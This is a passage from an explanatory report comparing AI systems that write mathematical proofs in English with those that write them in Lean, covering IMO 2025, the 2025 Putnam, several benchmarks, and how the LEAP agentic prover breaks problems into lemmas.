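The English draft doesn't have to be correct. Problem 4, for example, concerns infinite sequences in which each number is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the number before it. Aristotle's draft claimed that once such a sequence falls, it becomes strictly decreasing, and that an infinite sequence of positive integers can do this only if it eventually becomes constant. But a constant sequence isn't strictly decreasing, and a strictly decreasing sequence of positive integers can't go on forever. The draft had used "decreasing" in three different senses. Aristotle kept the main idea and repaired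 the error while formalizing the argument.

#### An obvious step that is awkward in Lean

Lean made Problem 1 harder. In the problem, n different lines cover every point of a triangular array with n points along each side. A line is "sunny" if it isn't parallel to any side of the triangle. The task is to find how many of the n lines can be sunny.

A person can solve this by counting the 3n − 3 points on the edge of the array. A line that doesn't run along a side passes through at most two of them, so n such lines cover at most 2n. When n is greater than 3, 2n is less than 3n − 3, so at least one line must run along a side. That line isn't sunny, and removing it leaves the same problem with n − 1 lines. Repeating this step reduces every case to n = 3, where checking by hand shows that there can be 0, 1 or 3 sunny lines.

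It is obvious from a drawing that a line crosses a triangle's boundary at most twice, but Harmonic reports that this fact is cumbersome to state and justify in Lean. Its system, Aristotle, instead found a more algebraic proof for Problem 1, using permutations that leave nothing in its original place. Problem 1 was also the one Seed-Prover did not finish by the deadline, though the organizers usually put one of the easier problems first.

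### A time lag of four days, or nine

The table gives the dates on which the companies announced their results. Both formal systems used separate engines for the geometry problem.

| System | Proof language | Announced | Days after OpenAI | Problems solved | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model | English | 19 July | 0 | 5 | 9 hours |
| Gemini Deep Think | English | 21 July | 2 | 5 | 9 hours |
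| Seed-Prover, by the deadline | Lean | 23 July | 4 | 4 | 3 days |
| Seed-Prover, after more searching | Lean | 23 July | 4 | 5 | More than 3 days |
| Aristotle | Lean | 28 July | 9 | 5 | Under 2 weeks |

The lag at gold level is four days if ByteDance's late proofs count and nine days if they don't. Harmonic claimed to be the first to formally verify all its solutions, according to The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content* (2025). But ByteDance had already reported five proofs on 23 July, and Harmonic's announcement also came after the organizers' deadline, so four days seems fairer. No formal system had a certified gold score by the 2025 deadline.

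The lag was only four days, so it depends heavily on when each company chose to publish. OpenAI announced at the first opportunity, and Google waited two days.

The systems differ more clearly in running time. Both English systems finished within the students' nine-hour limit, while Seed-Prover needed more than three days for the same five problems. ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025), published on 24 December, 158 days after OpenAI's announcement, reports that the next version proved the five problems in Lean within 16.5 hours. That was still nearly twice the students' limit. Deep Think explored several solutions at once, and Harmonic ran many copies of Aristotle's pipeline in parallel, so any of these systems may have used far more computation than its running time suggests.

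The formal systems also had human help that the English ones did not need. Experts at ByteDance and Harmonic wrote the formal versions of the problems by hand. Harmonic's experts formalized nothing else, since Aristotle translated its own lemmas. Google's model instead received hints and a collection of solutions.

ByteDance and Harmonic, like Google DeepMind in 2024, used a language model to propose answers to the problems that ask for one. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discover and Prove* that many formal benchmarks write the final answer into the statement, which removes what is often the hardest part of the problem. ByteDance and Harmonic avoided this flaw by not giving their systems the official answers. But the models that proposed the answers were doing informal mathematics, and Aristotle also relied on informal reasoning for its proof plans, so its gold-level score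 in Lean partly reflects how good informal reasoning had become.

### Informal systems take the lead

Two systems working in English had beaten the 28 points that Google DeepMind's formal systems earned in 2024, and one was a general-purpose OpenAI model not built for mathematics. Formal systems had reached silver level about a year before informal systems did, but informal systems reached gold level first, by a few days.

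Google had switched from its formal systems to Gemini, though Luong and Lockhart wrote that work on AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry was continuing. Liu and colleagues observed that most AI systems evaluated on the 2025 olympiad had moved to informal methods. In January 2026, Asperti and colleagues wrote that models still had limited ability to produce correct tactics.

Formal and informal systems solved the same five problems in July, so the contest is not evidence that informal systems could solve harder ones. The informal systems' advantage was that they were faster and didn't need the problems translated into a formal language.

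Harmonic's team agreed that the English results were impressive but argued that checking a complicated proof in natural language can be almost as hard as writing one. This hardly mattered at the olympiad, where the coordinators already had 630 students' solutions to mark and five more added little work.

The scores may also be weak evidence of progress. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and that Problem 6 was much harder than anything they had solved. Seed-Prover's record fits this argument. ByteDance lists Problem 3 of 2025 at 25 and Problems 4 and 5 at 15 on a scale of olympiad difficulty for human contestants. Seed-Prover also proved a 2017 problem rated 40 and a 2003 problem rated 35, though ByteDance cautions that the scale may not match difficulty in Lean.

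The gold threshold for students rose from 29 points in 2024 to 35 in 2025, so at least part of the difference between AlphaProof's 28 points and Gemini's 35 probably comes from easier problems. This doesn't affect comparisons between the 2025 systems, which were all given the same six problems.

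## 2025 to mid-2026: Testing models on the same problems in English and in Lean

The gold-level results of July 2025 came from systems that different companies had built for different kinds of proof. To measure the score gap between English and Lean, researchers have to give one model the same problems in both languages. Three teams ran such tests, or something close to them, between late 2025 and mid-2026, and the models did much better in English every time. In the most extreme case, a model proved 90 of 100 undergraduate theorems in English and one in Lean.

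### Correct in English, rejected by Lean

In *FATE*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on algebra. FATE-M has 150 textbook exercises, FATE-H has 100 problems at the level of honours or graduate exams, and FATE-X has 100 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams or beyond. Experienced Lean users wrote the formal statements. Each model had 64 attempts to write a complete Lean proof of each statement, without seeing the checker's response to any attempt. The best score was 62.7 per cent on FATE-M, 3 per cent on FATE-H and zero on FATE-X.

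Most of the models wrote a proof in English before the Lean code, without being told to. To see where the failures began, mathematicians graded the English part of one attempt per problem for four of the models. DeepSeek-R1, the only general-purpose model of the four, had a correct English proof for 71 problems in FATE-H and 33 in FATE-X. None of its 12,800 Lean attempts on those two sets passed. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in algebra, working in English with an average of half an hour per problem, solved 73 per cent of the FATE-H problems they tried and 21 per cent of the FATE-X problems.

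The other three graded models were specialized provers, and between 35 and 48 per cent of their English proofs on FATE-H were correct. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 from the same base model. The prover's success rate in English was nearly the same as the base model's, so its training in Lean had apparently not made it better at mathematics. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes found and fixed a flaw in its own argument, whereas the prover tended to start over or reword the same step.

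Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-ProofBench*, found a similar pattern in analysis, the branch of mathematics that deals with limits, continuity and integrals. They collected 100 undergraduate exercises and 100 problems from doctoral exams. Experts wrote the Lean statements, and three other experts translated each one back into ordinary mathematics to check that the meaning had not changed. Three openly available models then wrote one English proof per problem and made 32 attempts per problem in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 graded the English proofs.

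GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, wrote 90 fully correct English proofs at the undergraduate level and 75 at the doctoral level. The published averages imply that two of its 3,200 Lean attempts at the undergraduate problems passed, both for the same theorem, and none passed at the doctoral level. DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse in English, with 85 undergraduate and 66 doctoral proofs correct, but it did better in Lean, where it proved seven undergraduate and two doctoral theorems, so a model's skill in Lean depends on more than its skill in mathematics.

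Olympiad problems need less background knowledge than the problems in either of these tests. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) had Lean experts translate 60 olympiad-style problems into Lean from an English test in which human experts grade the solutions. The translated problems make up Lean-IMO-Bench, which has a Basic set and an Advanced set of 30 problems each.

The table puts the three comparisons together. Each English score comes from a single attempt per problem, and each Lean score is a pass@k.

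| Problem set | Score in English | Score in Lean | Lean attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATE-M | DeepSeek-R1, 94.7% | DeepSeek-R1, 34.7% | 64 |
| FATE-H | DeepSeek-R1, 71% | DeepSeek-R1, 0% | 64 |
| FATE-X | DeepSeek-R1, 33% | DeepSeek-R1, 0% | 64 |
| MA-ProofBench, undergraduate | GLM-5.1, 90% | GLM-5.1, 1% | 32 |
| MA-ProofBench, doctoral | GLM-5.1, 75% | GLM-5.1, 0% | 32 |
| Lean-IMO-Bench, Basic | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 55.2% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 20.0% | 128 |
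| Lean-IMO-Bench, Advanced | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 17.6% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.3% | 128 |

The last two rows don't strictly measure a score gap, because they compare two models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was tested in Lean, is newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro and had 128 attempts instead of one. Both differences favour Lean, so testing one model with equal attempts would probably have shown a wider gap. A single Lean attempt by Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded only 4.6 per cent of the time on the Basic set. However, the English score probably includes partial credit, which Lean never gives, because no whole number of solved problems out of 30 gives 55.2 per cent.

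### Handing over the proof

Kung and colleagues concluded that, because the model could already solve the problems in English, mathematical reasoning was not the bottleneck on Lean-IMO-Bench. Their scores don't quite support that conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned only 17.6 per cent on the Advanced set in English, so the mathematics was hard for it too.

Another experiment provides better evidence. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a correct English proof of each problem and asked it to write the proof in Lean. It solved the same number of problems as before, six Basic and one Advanced. Its success rate per attempt stayed at 4.6 per cent on the Basic set and rose from 0.2 to 0.8 per cent on the Advanced set. Since the model already had the proofs, not knowing how to solve the problems can't be the only reason it failed.

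In *MathCoPilot* (2026), by contrast, three models produced acceptable Lean proofs in 20 of 63 trials when they first wrote a proof in English, and in 10 of 63 when they did not. The sample is small, but all three models did better with the English proof. The results may differ because planning in English helps, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was already doing it on the olympiad problems, as most of the models in the algebra test did without instruction, so a second plan would add little.

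Even in the *MathCoPilot* trials, a correct plan did not always lead to a complete proof. On one problem, all three models identified the correct method for estimating an integral but submitted Lean files that still contained `sorry`.

### Why correct arguments fail in Lean

FATE reports an expert review of the 71 FATE-H attempts in which DeepSeek-R1 had the mathematics right. In 70 of them, the model's Lean code used a Mathlib theorem or definition that didn't exist or used a real one incorrectly. The model also misused Lean itself in 70, and in 63 it got the file's opening lines wrong, which the prompt had told it to leave alone. The Lean code did not depart from the English argument in any of the 71.

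The invented names arise because a Lean proof must cite a theorem by its exact name, with its inputs in the right order, while an English proof can appeal to "a standard result" and a reader will know which one. Mathlib's names follow conventions, so a model can guess one that looks right but doesn't exist. Pu and colleagues also found cases where the theorem existed but the model had left out its namespace, the prefix that Lean uses to tell similar names apart.

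Lean's names and commands also change over time. *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a test of graduate-level proofs in Lean, included reminders in its prompt to write `Nat.dvd_mul` instead of `nat.dvd_mul`, and `constructor` instead of `split`. The discouraged forms come from Lean 3, the previous version of the language, and a model that learned from old code will tend to repeat them.

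Lean is also strict about types, which record what kind of object each expression is. In analysis, the size of a set can be infinite (the whole number line has infinite length), so Mathlib measures sizes with a type called `ENNReal`, which contains the non-negative real numbers and infinity. Textbooks use "μ(E) < δ" to mean that the set E has size less than δ, without specifying the type of δ. If δ is an ordinary real number, Lean requires a conversion before comparing the two, and then a proof that the conversion behaves as expected. Pu and colleagues report that confusion between real numbers and `ENNReal` was the most common type error in their test.

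A model can also choose a valid tactic that can't prove the claim. *MathAdv* (2026) describes proofs that begin with a reasonable idea and then apply a tactic for linear arithmetic to a claim about divisibility.

#### When the library runs out

For 38 per cent of the problems in FATE-X, the team had to write definitions that Mathlib lacks, an average of 2.4 for each of these problems. One defines a Gorenstein ring, an algebraic structure with a well-developed theory. A Lean prover has to rebuild the parts of that theory it needs from the definition, and the models rarely tried to write the extra lemmas.

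Pham, Karimov and colleagues (2026), in *TheoremBench*, measured how much such lemmas help. They took classical theorems with existing Lean proofs and gave each model 64 attempts, with and without the supporting results those proofs used. With those results, the small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 26.3 per cent of the theorems, up from 5.3 per cent. Another prover rose from 5.3 to 12.3 per cent, and a third barely improved. A fourth model, which doesn't reason before it answers, stayed at 3.5 per cent, so some models can't use the right lemma even when given it.

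#### Steps that people call obvious

*From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) gives several examples of steps that are obvious to people but laborious in Lean. In it, the mathematics start-up Axiom comments on the Lean proofs its system wrote for the December 2025 Putnam competition, a contest for North American undergraduates. The proof of problem A2 needs the fact that cos x never exceeds 1 − 4x²/π² between 0 and π/2. A graph makes this obvious, but proving it in Lean took up one of the two largest parts of the solution. In problem B2, proving that a certain quantity is positive, which is simple for a person, took more than 60 lines.

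Problem A4 asks, in effect, for 2,025 matrices arranged in a circle so that each commutes only with itself and its two neighbours. The system cleverly built them from 2,025 directions in three-dimensional space, with only neighbouring directions at right angles. Most of the Lean proof verifies that such a circle of directions exists, which Axiom notes a mathematician would accept as intuitive.

#### One error in a long file

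Because Lean rejects a proof if any step is faulty, long proofs fail more often than their individual steps do. In *ProofGap*, Xie, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured this with 280 exercises from a standard collection in analysis. They split the textbook solutions into steps and translated each step into a separate Lean statement, then tested models on one step from each exercise and on the whole exercise. With eight attempts at each, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 both proved 87.9 per cent of the steps, but only 21.4 and 13.9 per cent of the whole exercises, respectively.

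The compounding chance of failure at each step accounts for much of this. If each step independently had an 88 per cent chance of success, a nine-step proof would succeed about 32 per cent of the time. The measured rates are lower still, probably because a model writing the whole proof must also decide which intermediate facts to prove, whereas in the step test it is given everything the earlier steps established.

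### Two paragraphs of English, 2,054 lines of Lean

Problem A5 of the same Putnam competition shows how this extra work adds up. For a pattern s of n − 1 rises and falls, the problem defines f(s) as the number of ways to arrange the numbers 1 to n in a row that follows the pattern, and asks which patterns make f(s) largest. For n = 3, the pattern rise-rise allows only 1, 2, 3, while rise-fall allows both 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1. For every n, the answer is the two patterns that alternate between rises and falls.

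Axiom's mathematicians and its prover found the same idea, which is to look at where the largest number, n, or the smallest, 1, sits in the row. Away from the ends, n can only sit at a peak, where a rise comes before a fall, and 1 can only sit at a trough. Suppose one of them is at position k, and cut the row there. Of the remaining n − 1 numbers, k − 1 go to the left of the cut, and there are C(n − 1, k − 1) ways to choose them, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things from a. After that choice, the two sides don't affect each other, so the number of arrangements is the count for the left part of the pattern times the count for the right part. Every arrangement gets counted twice, once at n and once at 1, which gives

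> 2f(s) = the sum, over k from 1 to n, of ε(s, k) × C(n − 1, k − 1) × f(left part) × f(right part)

Here ε(s, k) is 1 if k is at either end of the row or the pattern changes direction at k, and 0 otherwise. For n = 3 and rise-fall, the three terms are 1, 2 and 1, so 2f(s) = 4 and f(s) = 2, as above. For rise-rise, the middle term is 0, so 2f(s) = 2.

The answer follows by induction. An alternating pattern changes direction at every position, so none of its terms disappears. Its left and right parts also alternate, so they have the largest possible counts. Any other pattern loses at least one term and gains nothing elsewhere.

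Much of the work in Lean is proving that the two sides don't affect each other. The numbers on the left of the cut might be 2, 5 and 9, while f counts arrangements of 1, 2 and 3. A reader sees at once that only their order matters, but a Lean proof has to define a function that relabels 2, 5 and 9 as 1, 2 and 3 and prove that it preserves order. It also has to prove that cutting a row and gluing it back together are inverses, because otherwise the count could be wrong.

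The Lean proof must also convert between positions in the full row and positions in its left part, which is a shorter sequence with its own numbering. When k = 1, there is nothing to the left of the cut, and the formula k − 2 for the number of signs there gives −1. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers returns 0 for 1 − 2, so a proof that overlooks this case may go wrong without any warning. The English proof covers all such cases with the remark that f is 1 when a part is empty.

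Axiom's Lean proof of A5 is 2,054 lines long. Kung and colleagues list A5 as the slowest of the twelve problems for three systems. It took their own system 122 minutes, Axiom's 518 and Numina-Lean-Agent 2,040. The delay therefore varies by system, but the times don't show which method is best because the systems used different models and settings.

Axiom says that the file could also be shorter. Pham and colleagues found that when the small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 succeeded, its proofs were typically almost eight times as long as the existing Lean proofs of the same results. Some of the 2,054 lines are probably necessary in a formal proof, and others are probably there because nothing required the prover to be brief.

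### How far to trust the measurements

A lenient grader would make the English scores too high, and o3-mini was lenient on the olympiad proofs of spring 2025. GLM-5.1's scores of 90 and 75 depend on grading by GPT-5.5, though that is a much later model than o3-mini. Even if half of the undergraduate proofs GPT-5.5 passed were wrong, GLM-5.1 would have proved 45 theorems in English and one in Lean. Human experts graded the algebra test, and the gap on FATE-H was 71 points. Lenient grading may therefore have widened the gap in analysis, but it can't explain the whole gap.

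All three teams, however, compared one attempt in English with 32 to 128 in Lean, so the table understates the gap between a model's English and Lean performance on a single attempt.

The English scores in FATE are also slightly too low as a measure of mathematical ability, because the models wrote the English while working towards a Lean proof. When the team tested this with DeepSeek-R1 on FATE-X, the model's English proofs were correct for 33 per cent of problems when the team asked for Lean code, and for 43 per cent when it gave the problem in English and asked only for an ordinary proof.

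Token limits may have lowered the Lean scores. Xie and colleagues capped each attempt at 8,192 tokens, Pu and colleagues at about 32,000, and the algebra test at 64,000. A tight cap matters little for a single step, but it can cut off a model in the middle of a long proof, so it may account for some of the drop in scores from steps to whole exercises.

The most serious problem is that the models in the table had to write their Lean proofs without feedback from Lean. People who write Lean watch the proof state change after every line and correct mistakes as the checker reports them. Kung and colleagues tested models with similar feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 20.0 per cent of the Basic set with 128 independent attempts, and 36.6 per cent with one attempt followed by up to 20 revisions based on the checker's messages. The specialized Goedel-Prover-V2 did not benefit from the messages, falling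 from 10.0 to 6.6 per cent. An agentic prover that Kung and colleagues built on the same Gemini model reached 83.3 per cent on the Basic set and 56.7 per cent on the Advanced set.

Those last figures are higher than the English scores in the table, although the English scores come from an older model given one attempt. The table therefore shows a real gap for models that write Lean in one go, but it is much weaker evidence of what the same models can do with the checker's help.

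### Scores when models can run Lean

For FormalProofBench, Ravi and colleagues collected 200 problems from graduate textbooks and qualifying exams and kept them private so that models couldn't learn the answers in training. A model receives each problem in English and in Lean. It can search Mathlib, run Lean code and read the errors, and it has 40 turns to submit a proof. In the March 2026 paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 33.5 per cent, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 18.5 per cent.

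The evaluation company Vals AI, which maintains the test, has since revised it. According to Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), four systems had perfect scores on the revised version's 100 private problems as of 29 October 2026. Three were general-purpose Claude models (Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1), and the fourth was AlephProver, a specialized system from the company Logical Intelligence. On average, Sonnet 5.5 took less than six minutes and cost 56 cents per problem. GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 99 per cent.

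Vals AI warns against comparing these scores with those from earlier versions, so the rise from 33.5 to 100 per cent isn't a reliable measure of progress. But the revised leaderboard includes some older models, and the February 2026 preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 26 per cent on the same problems, while Gemini 4 Argon solved nearly all of them.

FormalProofBench has no matching English scores, so it can't show the gap between English and Lean for most models. But the three Claude models can't score higher in English than in Lean on these problems, because no English score can exceed 100 per cent.

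Many other models are still far from that point. GLM 5.3, a later version of the model that did so well on analysis in English, scored 49 per cent. Some models scored low because they misjudged when to stop, rather than because their mathematics or Lean was poor. DeepSeek V4 proved nearly everything it submitted, but it scored 16 per cent because it usually used up its 40 turns without submitting anything. Other models spent their turns searching Mathlib for a theorem that doesn't exist.

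The choice of problems also helped. Ravi and colleagues included only problems that people could both state and prove with Mathlib as it stood, which removes one of the main causes of the gap. Even so, one problem, about the dimension of the intersection of two geometric shapes, needed a lot of theory that the library lacked. Harmonic's Aristotle wrote about 450 lines of supporting results before proving the theorem. AlephProver failed on it with a $75 budget, then succeeded in a second run that cost $113. According to Vals AI's notes, no language model had solved it, but the three perfect scores imply that Claude models have since done so. More than a third of the problems in FATE-X start from definitions that Mathlib doesn't have, so it is a better test of whether these newer models can manage without the library.

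## December 2025 to July 2026: Formal provers reach perfect contest scores

The Claude models that scored 100 per cent on ProofBench in 2026 could run Lean, read its error messages and try again. Specialized systems already worked this way in 2025. One of them proved all twelve problems from that December's Putnam competition in Lean within days of the contest, while the best English solutions marked by the contest's own graders earned 86 per cent.

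### AxiomProver on the Putnam

The Putnam is a six-hour exam with twelve problems worth ten points each. According to the Mathematical Association of America's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026), 4,335 students took the exam on 6 December 2025. The top score was 110 out of 120, the average was about 10 and the median was 2.

Axiom entered AxiomProver, a system of several cooperating AI agents that writes Lean. A Putnam proctor gave the company the problems for each half of the exam once that half had begun. AxiomProver proved eight problems by the end of the exam and the other four (A5, A6, B4 and B6) over the following days. Axiom published all twelve proofs in January. The table gives the figures from Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* for six of the proofs.

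| Problem | Solved | Time (minutes) | Tokens | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | During the exam | 43 | 2.9 million | 340 |
| A3 | During the exam | 165 | 8 million | 1,333 |
| B5 | During the exam | 354 | 18 million | 1,495 |
| B4 | Afterwards | 112 | 249,000 | 1,061 |
| A6 | Afterwards | 259 | 16 million | 588 |
| B6 | Afterwards | 494 | 21 million | 1,019 |

A proof's length is a poor measure of how much work it took. A6 required 64 times as many tokens as B4, but its proof is only about half as long.

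The times are harder to interpret. AxiomProver solved B5 during the exam, yet its listed time is 354 minutes. The exam lasts 360 minutes, and the company didn't have the B problems until the second half, so the figure can't be the time between receiving the problem and proving it. It may add up the work of agents that ran at the same time.

Axiom's two accounts also leave out who translated the problems into Lean and whether the Lean statements included the answers. Several problems require an answer as well as a proof, so including the answers would have made the task easier.

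#### What it solved

In Problem A3, Alice and Bob start with a string of n zeros and take turns adding 1 to a digit or subtracting 1 from it. Every digit must stay 0, 1 or 2, no string may appear twice, and a player who can't move loses. Alice goes first.

Bob can always win by pairing up the strings. Each string except the one with only zeros is paired with the string made by changing its first nonzero digit from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1, so 0120 is paired with 0220. Each time Alice moves to a new string, Bob moves to its partner. The partner must be unused, because the players use up the strings in pairs, so Bob always has a move and Alice eventually runs out of moves.

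Axiom's staff had not expected their system to solve a game problem, and they admitted to some luck. Bob's strategy is so simple that the proof doesn't have to explore all the ways the game could go.

Nearly all of the company's mathematicians failed to solve Problem A6. The problem defines a sequence by b(0) = 0 and b(n+1) = 2b(n)² + b(n) + 1, so the first terms are 0, 1, 4, 37 and 2,776. Solvers must prove that, for every positive integer k, b(2ᵏ⁺¹) − 2b(2ᵏ) is divisible by 2²ᵏ⁺² but not by 2²ᵏ⁺³. For k = 1, the difference is 2,776 − 2 × 4 = 2,768, or 16 × 173, which is divisible by 16 but not by 32.

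One of the mathematicians had the right idea, which uses a number system where high powers of 2 count as small, but he didn't finish the proof. AxiomProver finished it using calculations that Axiom called "wonderfully clunky".

Axiom also doubted that its system could solve B1, a geometry problem about colouring the plane, because it had no geometry engine like those of Google DeepMind and ByteDance. Zhao (2026), in *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, suspected that the system had used coordinates instead of classical geometry. Joseph Myers replied that solving geometry without a special engine could be a useful test, because a prover needs general methods to work in the many areas of mathematics that Mathlib barely covers. He added that Mathlib covers Euclidean geometry better than it covers much advanced mathematics, so success on B1 doesn't guarantee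 success in those areas.

### The same exam in English

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how MathArena, the project that graded models on the 2025 United States olympiad, had the Putnam's own graders mark six sets of AI solutions written in English. The graders used the same marking scheme as for students and knew that AI had written the solutions, but not which system had written which set. The best set scored 86 per cent, about 103 points, which would have placed it among the top three students. It came from DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, combined with a method for checking and revising proofs that DeepSeek had developed for another model, DeepSeekMath-V2.

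Nomos 1, an openly available system, did less well. Nous Research, the company that built it, reports that a human expert gave it 87 points, compared with 24 for a Qwen3 model under the same conditions. To choose an answer to each problem, Nomos 1 generates many solutions, groups them by their conclusions, and keeps the group it judges correct, even if that group isn't the largest. The remaining solutions then compete in pairs in a knockout tournament, with ties broken at random. A Lean prover can instead select a proof by checking which ones the Lean kernel accepts.

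DeepSeekMath-V2 scored higher, 118, but on the 2024 exam, whose problems had been public for almost a year when DeepSeek reported the score. VentureBeat's *Nous Research just released Nomos 1* mentions this score alongside the Nomos result, so the two are easy to confuse.

The English systems may still have been ahead on exam day. AxiomProver's eight proofs would be worth 80 points, and the best English entry earned about 103, although MathArena doesn't report how long its systems ran. Within days, AxiomProver had proved all twelve problems, while none of the English entries had earned full marks. The lag for a complete Putnam exam is therefore negative, because the formal system earned a perfect score first. The exact length of the lag is unknown because MathArena used only systems available in December 2025, and a later model might now get full marks in English.

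The kernel also gave Axiom an advantage at the end of the exam, because the company knew exactly which four problems still needed work.

### How LEAP builds a proof

Axiom's January post promised a technical report on AxiomProver but gave few details of how it works. Kung and colleagues, most of them at Google, describe their own agentic prover, LEAP, in much more detail. It uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model, without any extra training in Lean. Given a theorem stated in Lean, it works as follows:

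1. The model writes a proof in English.
2. It translates the proof into Lean, using a search tool to find theorems in Mathlib.
3. Lean checks the result. If there are errors, the model reads the messages and revises its code.
4. If the revisions don't succeed, the model writes a plan in English that reduces the theorem to smaller lemmas. It then turns the plan into a Lean sketch that proves the theorem from those lemmas. The lemmas themselves still have `sorry` in place of proofs, but the main proof may not contain any.
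5. Lean checks the sketch, and a language model reviews the plan. The reviewer asks whether the lemmas are relevant, whether they are easier than the theorem, and whether they offer a plausible route to a complete proof.
6. If the plan passes, LEAP starts again from the first step with each lemma. If it gets stuck, it goes back and tries a different plan.

Take the game in A3. One possible plan (not necessarily the one LEAP used) has three lemmas:

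- Changing the first nonzero digit from 1 to 2, or from 2 to 1, is a legal move, and doing it twice restores the original string.
- If the used strings other than the all-zero one form complete pairs when Alice moves, Bob can reply and complete a new pair.
- The game must end, because there are only finitely many strings.

The sketch would prove that Bob wins, assuming these three facts. Lean can confirm that this argument is valid before anyone has proved the lemmas. LEAP can then work on each lemma separately, so a mistake in one doesn't affect a finished proof of another.

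#### A graph of goals and plans

LEAP stores its progress in a graph that connects each goal to the plans for proving it, and each plan to its lemmas. A goal needs only one successful plan, but a plan succeeds only if all its lemmas are proved. Before adding a plan, LEAP checks that the plan wouldn't create a loop, in which one lemma depends on another that depends on the first.

If two plans need the same lemma, LEAP proves it once and uses it in both. The model can also add lemmas that the current plan doesn't need but that may be useful later. Kung and colleagues tested a version that couldn't share lemmas between plans. On Lean-IMO-Bench, their set of olympiad-style problems, it scored 10 percentage points lower on the Basic problems and almost 17 points lower on the Advanced ones.

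#### Why a model has to review the plans

Lean can check whether a plan is logically valid, but not whether it is useful. For example, it accepts a plan to prove a theorem by first proving the same theorem, including longer versions in which the repetition is harder to spot.

In a test with its reviewer removed, LEAP got stuck in a loop on A5, the hardest Putnam problem for the system. The goal was to show that two collections of arrangements were the same size. LEAP replaced the names of the collections with their definitions, which gave a lemma that looked different from the goal. Its next plan put the names back, which made the proposed lemma identical to the goal. LEAP treated this as a new step and repeated the cycle until its budget ran out. It did not solve A5 in eight runs, whereas the full system solved it in two. Because the test covers only one problem, it shows how LEAP can fail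 without a reviewer but not how often.

### Putnam results for seven systems

Kung and colleagues compared LEAP with six other systems on the 2025 Putnam problems.

| System | Problems proved | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 12 | 128 attempts per problem, no feedback |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 0 of 12 | 128 attempts per problem, no feedback |
| Hilbert | 4 of 12 | Two runs, up to seven days each |
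| Aristotle | 9 of 12 | Two runs |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 12 of 12 | Developers' own result |
| AxiomProver | 12 of 12 | Developers' own result |
| LEAP | 12 of 12 | Two runs |

The first and last rows use the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Alone, it failed on every problem in 1,536 attempts, but as part of LEAP it proved all twelve. Hilbert combined the same model with the specialized Goedel-Prover-V2. Kung and colleagues suggest that Hilbert wasted effort by repeatedly returning to closely related lemmas. Numina-Lean-Agent is a general coding agent that works with Lean.

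LEAP's result came months after the exam, when the problems and Axiom's proofs were already public, so Gemini 3.1 Pro may have seen some of them in training. It solved none of the problems without LEAP, which suggests that it had not memorized the Lean proofs, but it could still have learned the ideas behind them. AxiomProver's first eight proofs don't raise this concern, because it produced them during the exam.

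Kung and colleagues add up the reported running times for each system's twelve proofs. LEAP took 822 minutes, AxiomProver 2,682 and Numina-Lean-Agent 3,889. These totals are weak evidence about relative speed because AxiomProver's includes the puzzling 354 minutes for B5. LEAP's longest time on a single problem was 122 minutes, so a similar system running all the problems in parallel could plausibly finish within the six hours students get.

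### Olympiad problems in Lean and in English

The olympiad-style problems in Lean-IMO-Bench make it possible to compare the improvements one at a time. Every row of the table except the last uses Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Method | Basic | Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| 128 separate attempts in Lean | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| One attempt in Lean, up to 20 revisions | 36.6% | Not reported |
| LEAP without shared lemmas | 73.3% | 40.0% |
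| LEAP | 83.3% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 in English | 99.0% | 61.9% |

The largest gain on the Basic set came from splitting problems into lemmas, although LEAP probably also used more computation than the simpler methods.

The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble* gives the human-graded English scores. Among the models compared, DeepSeekMath-V2 scored highest on the Basic set and second highest on the Advanced set. The scores date from November 2025, so newer models would probably do better. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, GPT-5.5 scored 98 per cent on the 2026 United States olympiad, while the best model released before the 2025 olympiad scored just under 5 per cent on that year's contest.

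LEAP and DeepSeekMath-V2 differ by 16 points on the Basic set and 5 on the Advanced set. Their scores are not strictly comparable, because the two systems use different models and only the English score can include partial credit.

On the Basic set, LEAP proved all 24 problems in algebra, number theory and combinatorics, but only one of the six in geometry. On the Advanced set, it proved all 14 problems in algebra and number theory, two of the eight in combinatorics and one of the eight in geometry. Kung and colleagues point out that olympiad geometry is hard to formalize in Lean without special tools, and LEAP doesn't have a geometry engine. The combinatorics failures are harder to explain. The model may have lacked the ideas, or it may have had trouble expressing them in Lean. AlphaProof was also weak in combinatorics, even with 500 TPU-days per problem.

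### Informal reasoning as the planner

In 2024, AlphaProof searched for proofs entirely in Lean. Many of its successors instead use a general language model to plan the proof in ordinary language. Kung and colleagues list Aristotle, Seed-Prover 1.5, Hilbert and AlphaProof Nexus among the systems that combine a general model with a specialized prover. LEAP has no specialized prover, and the same model writes both the English plans and the Lean code.

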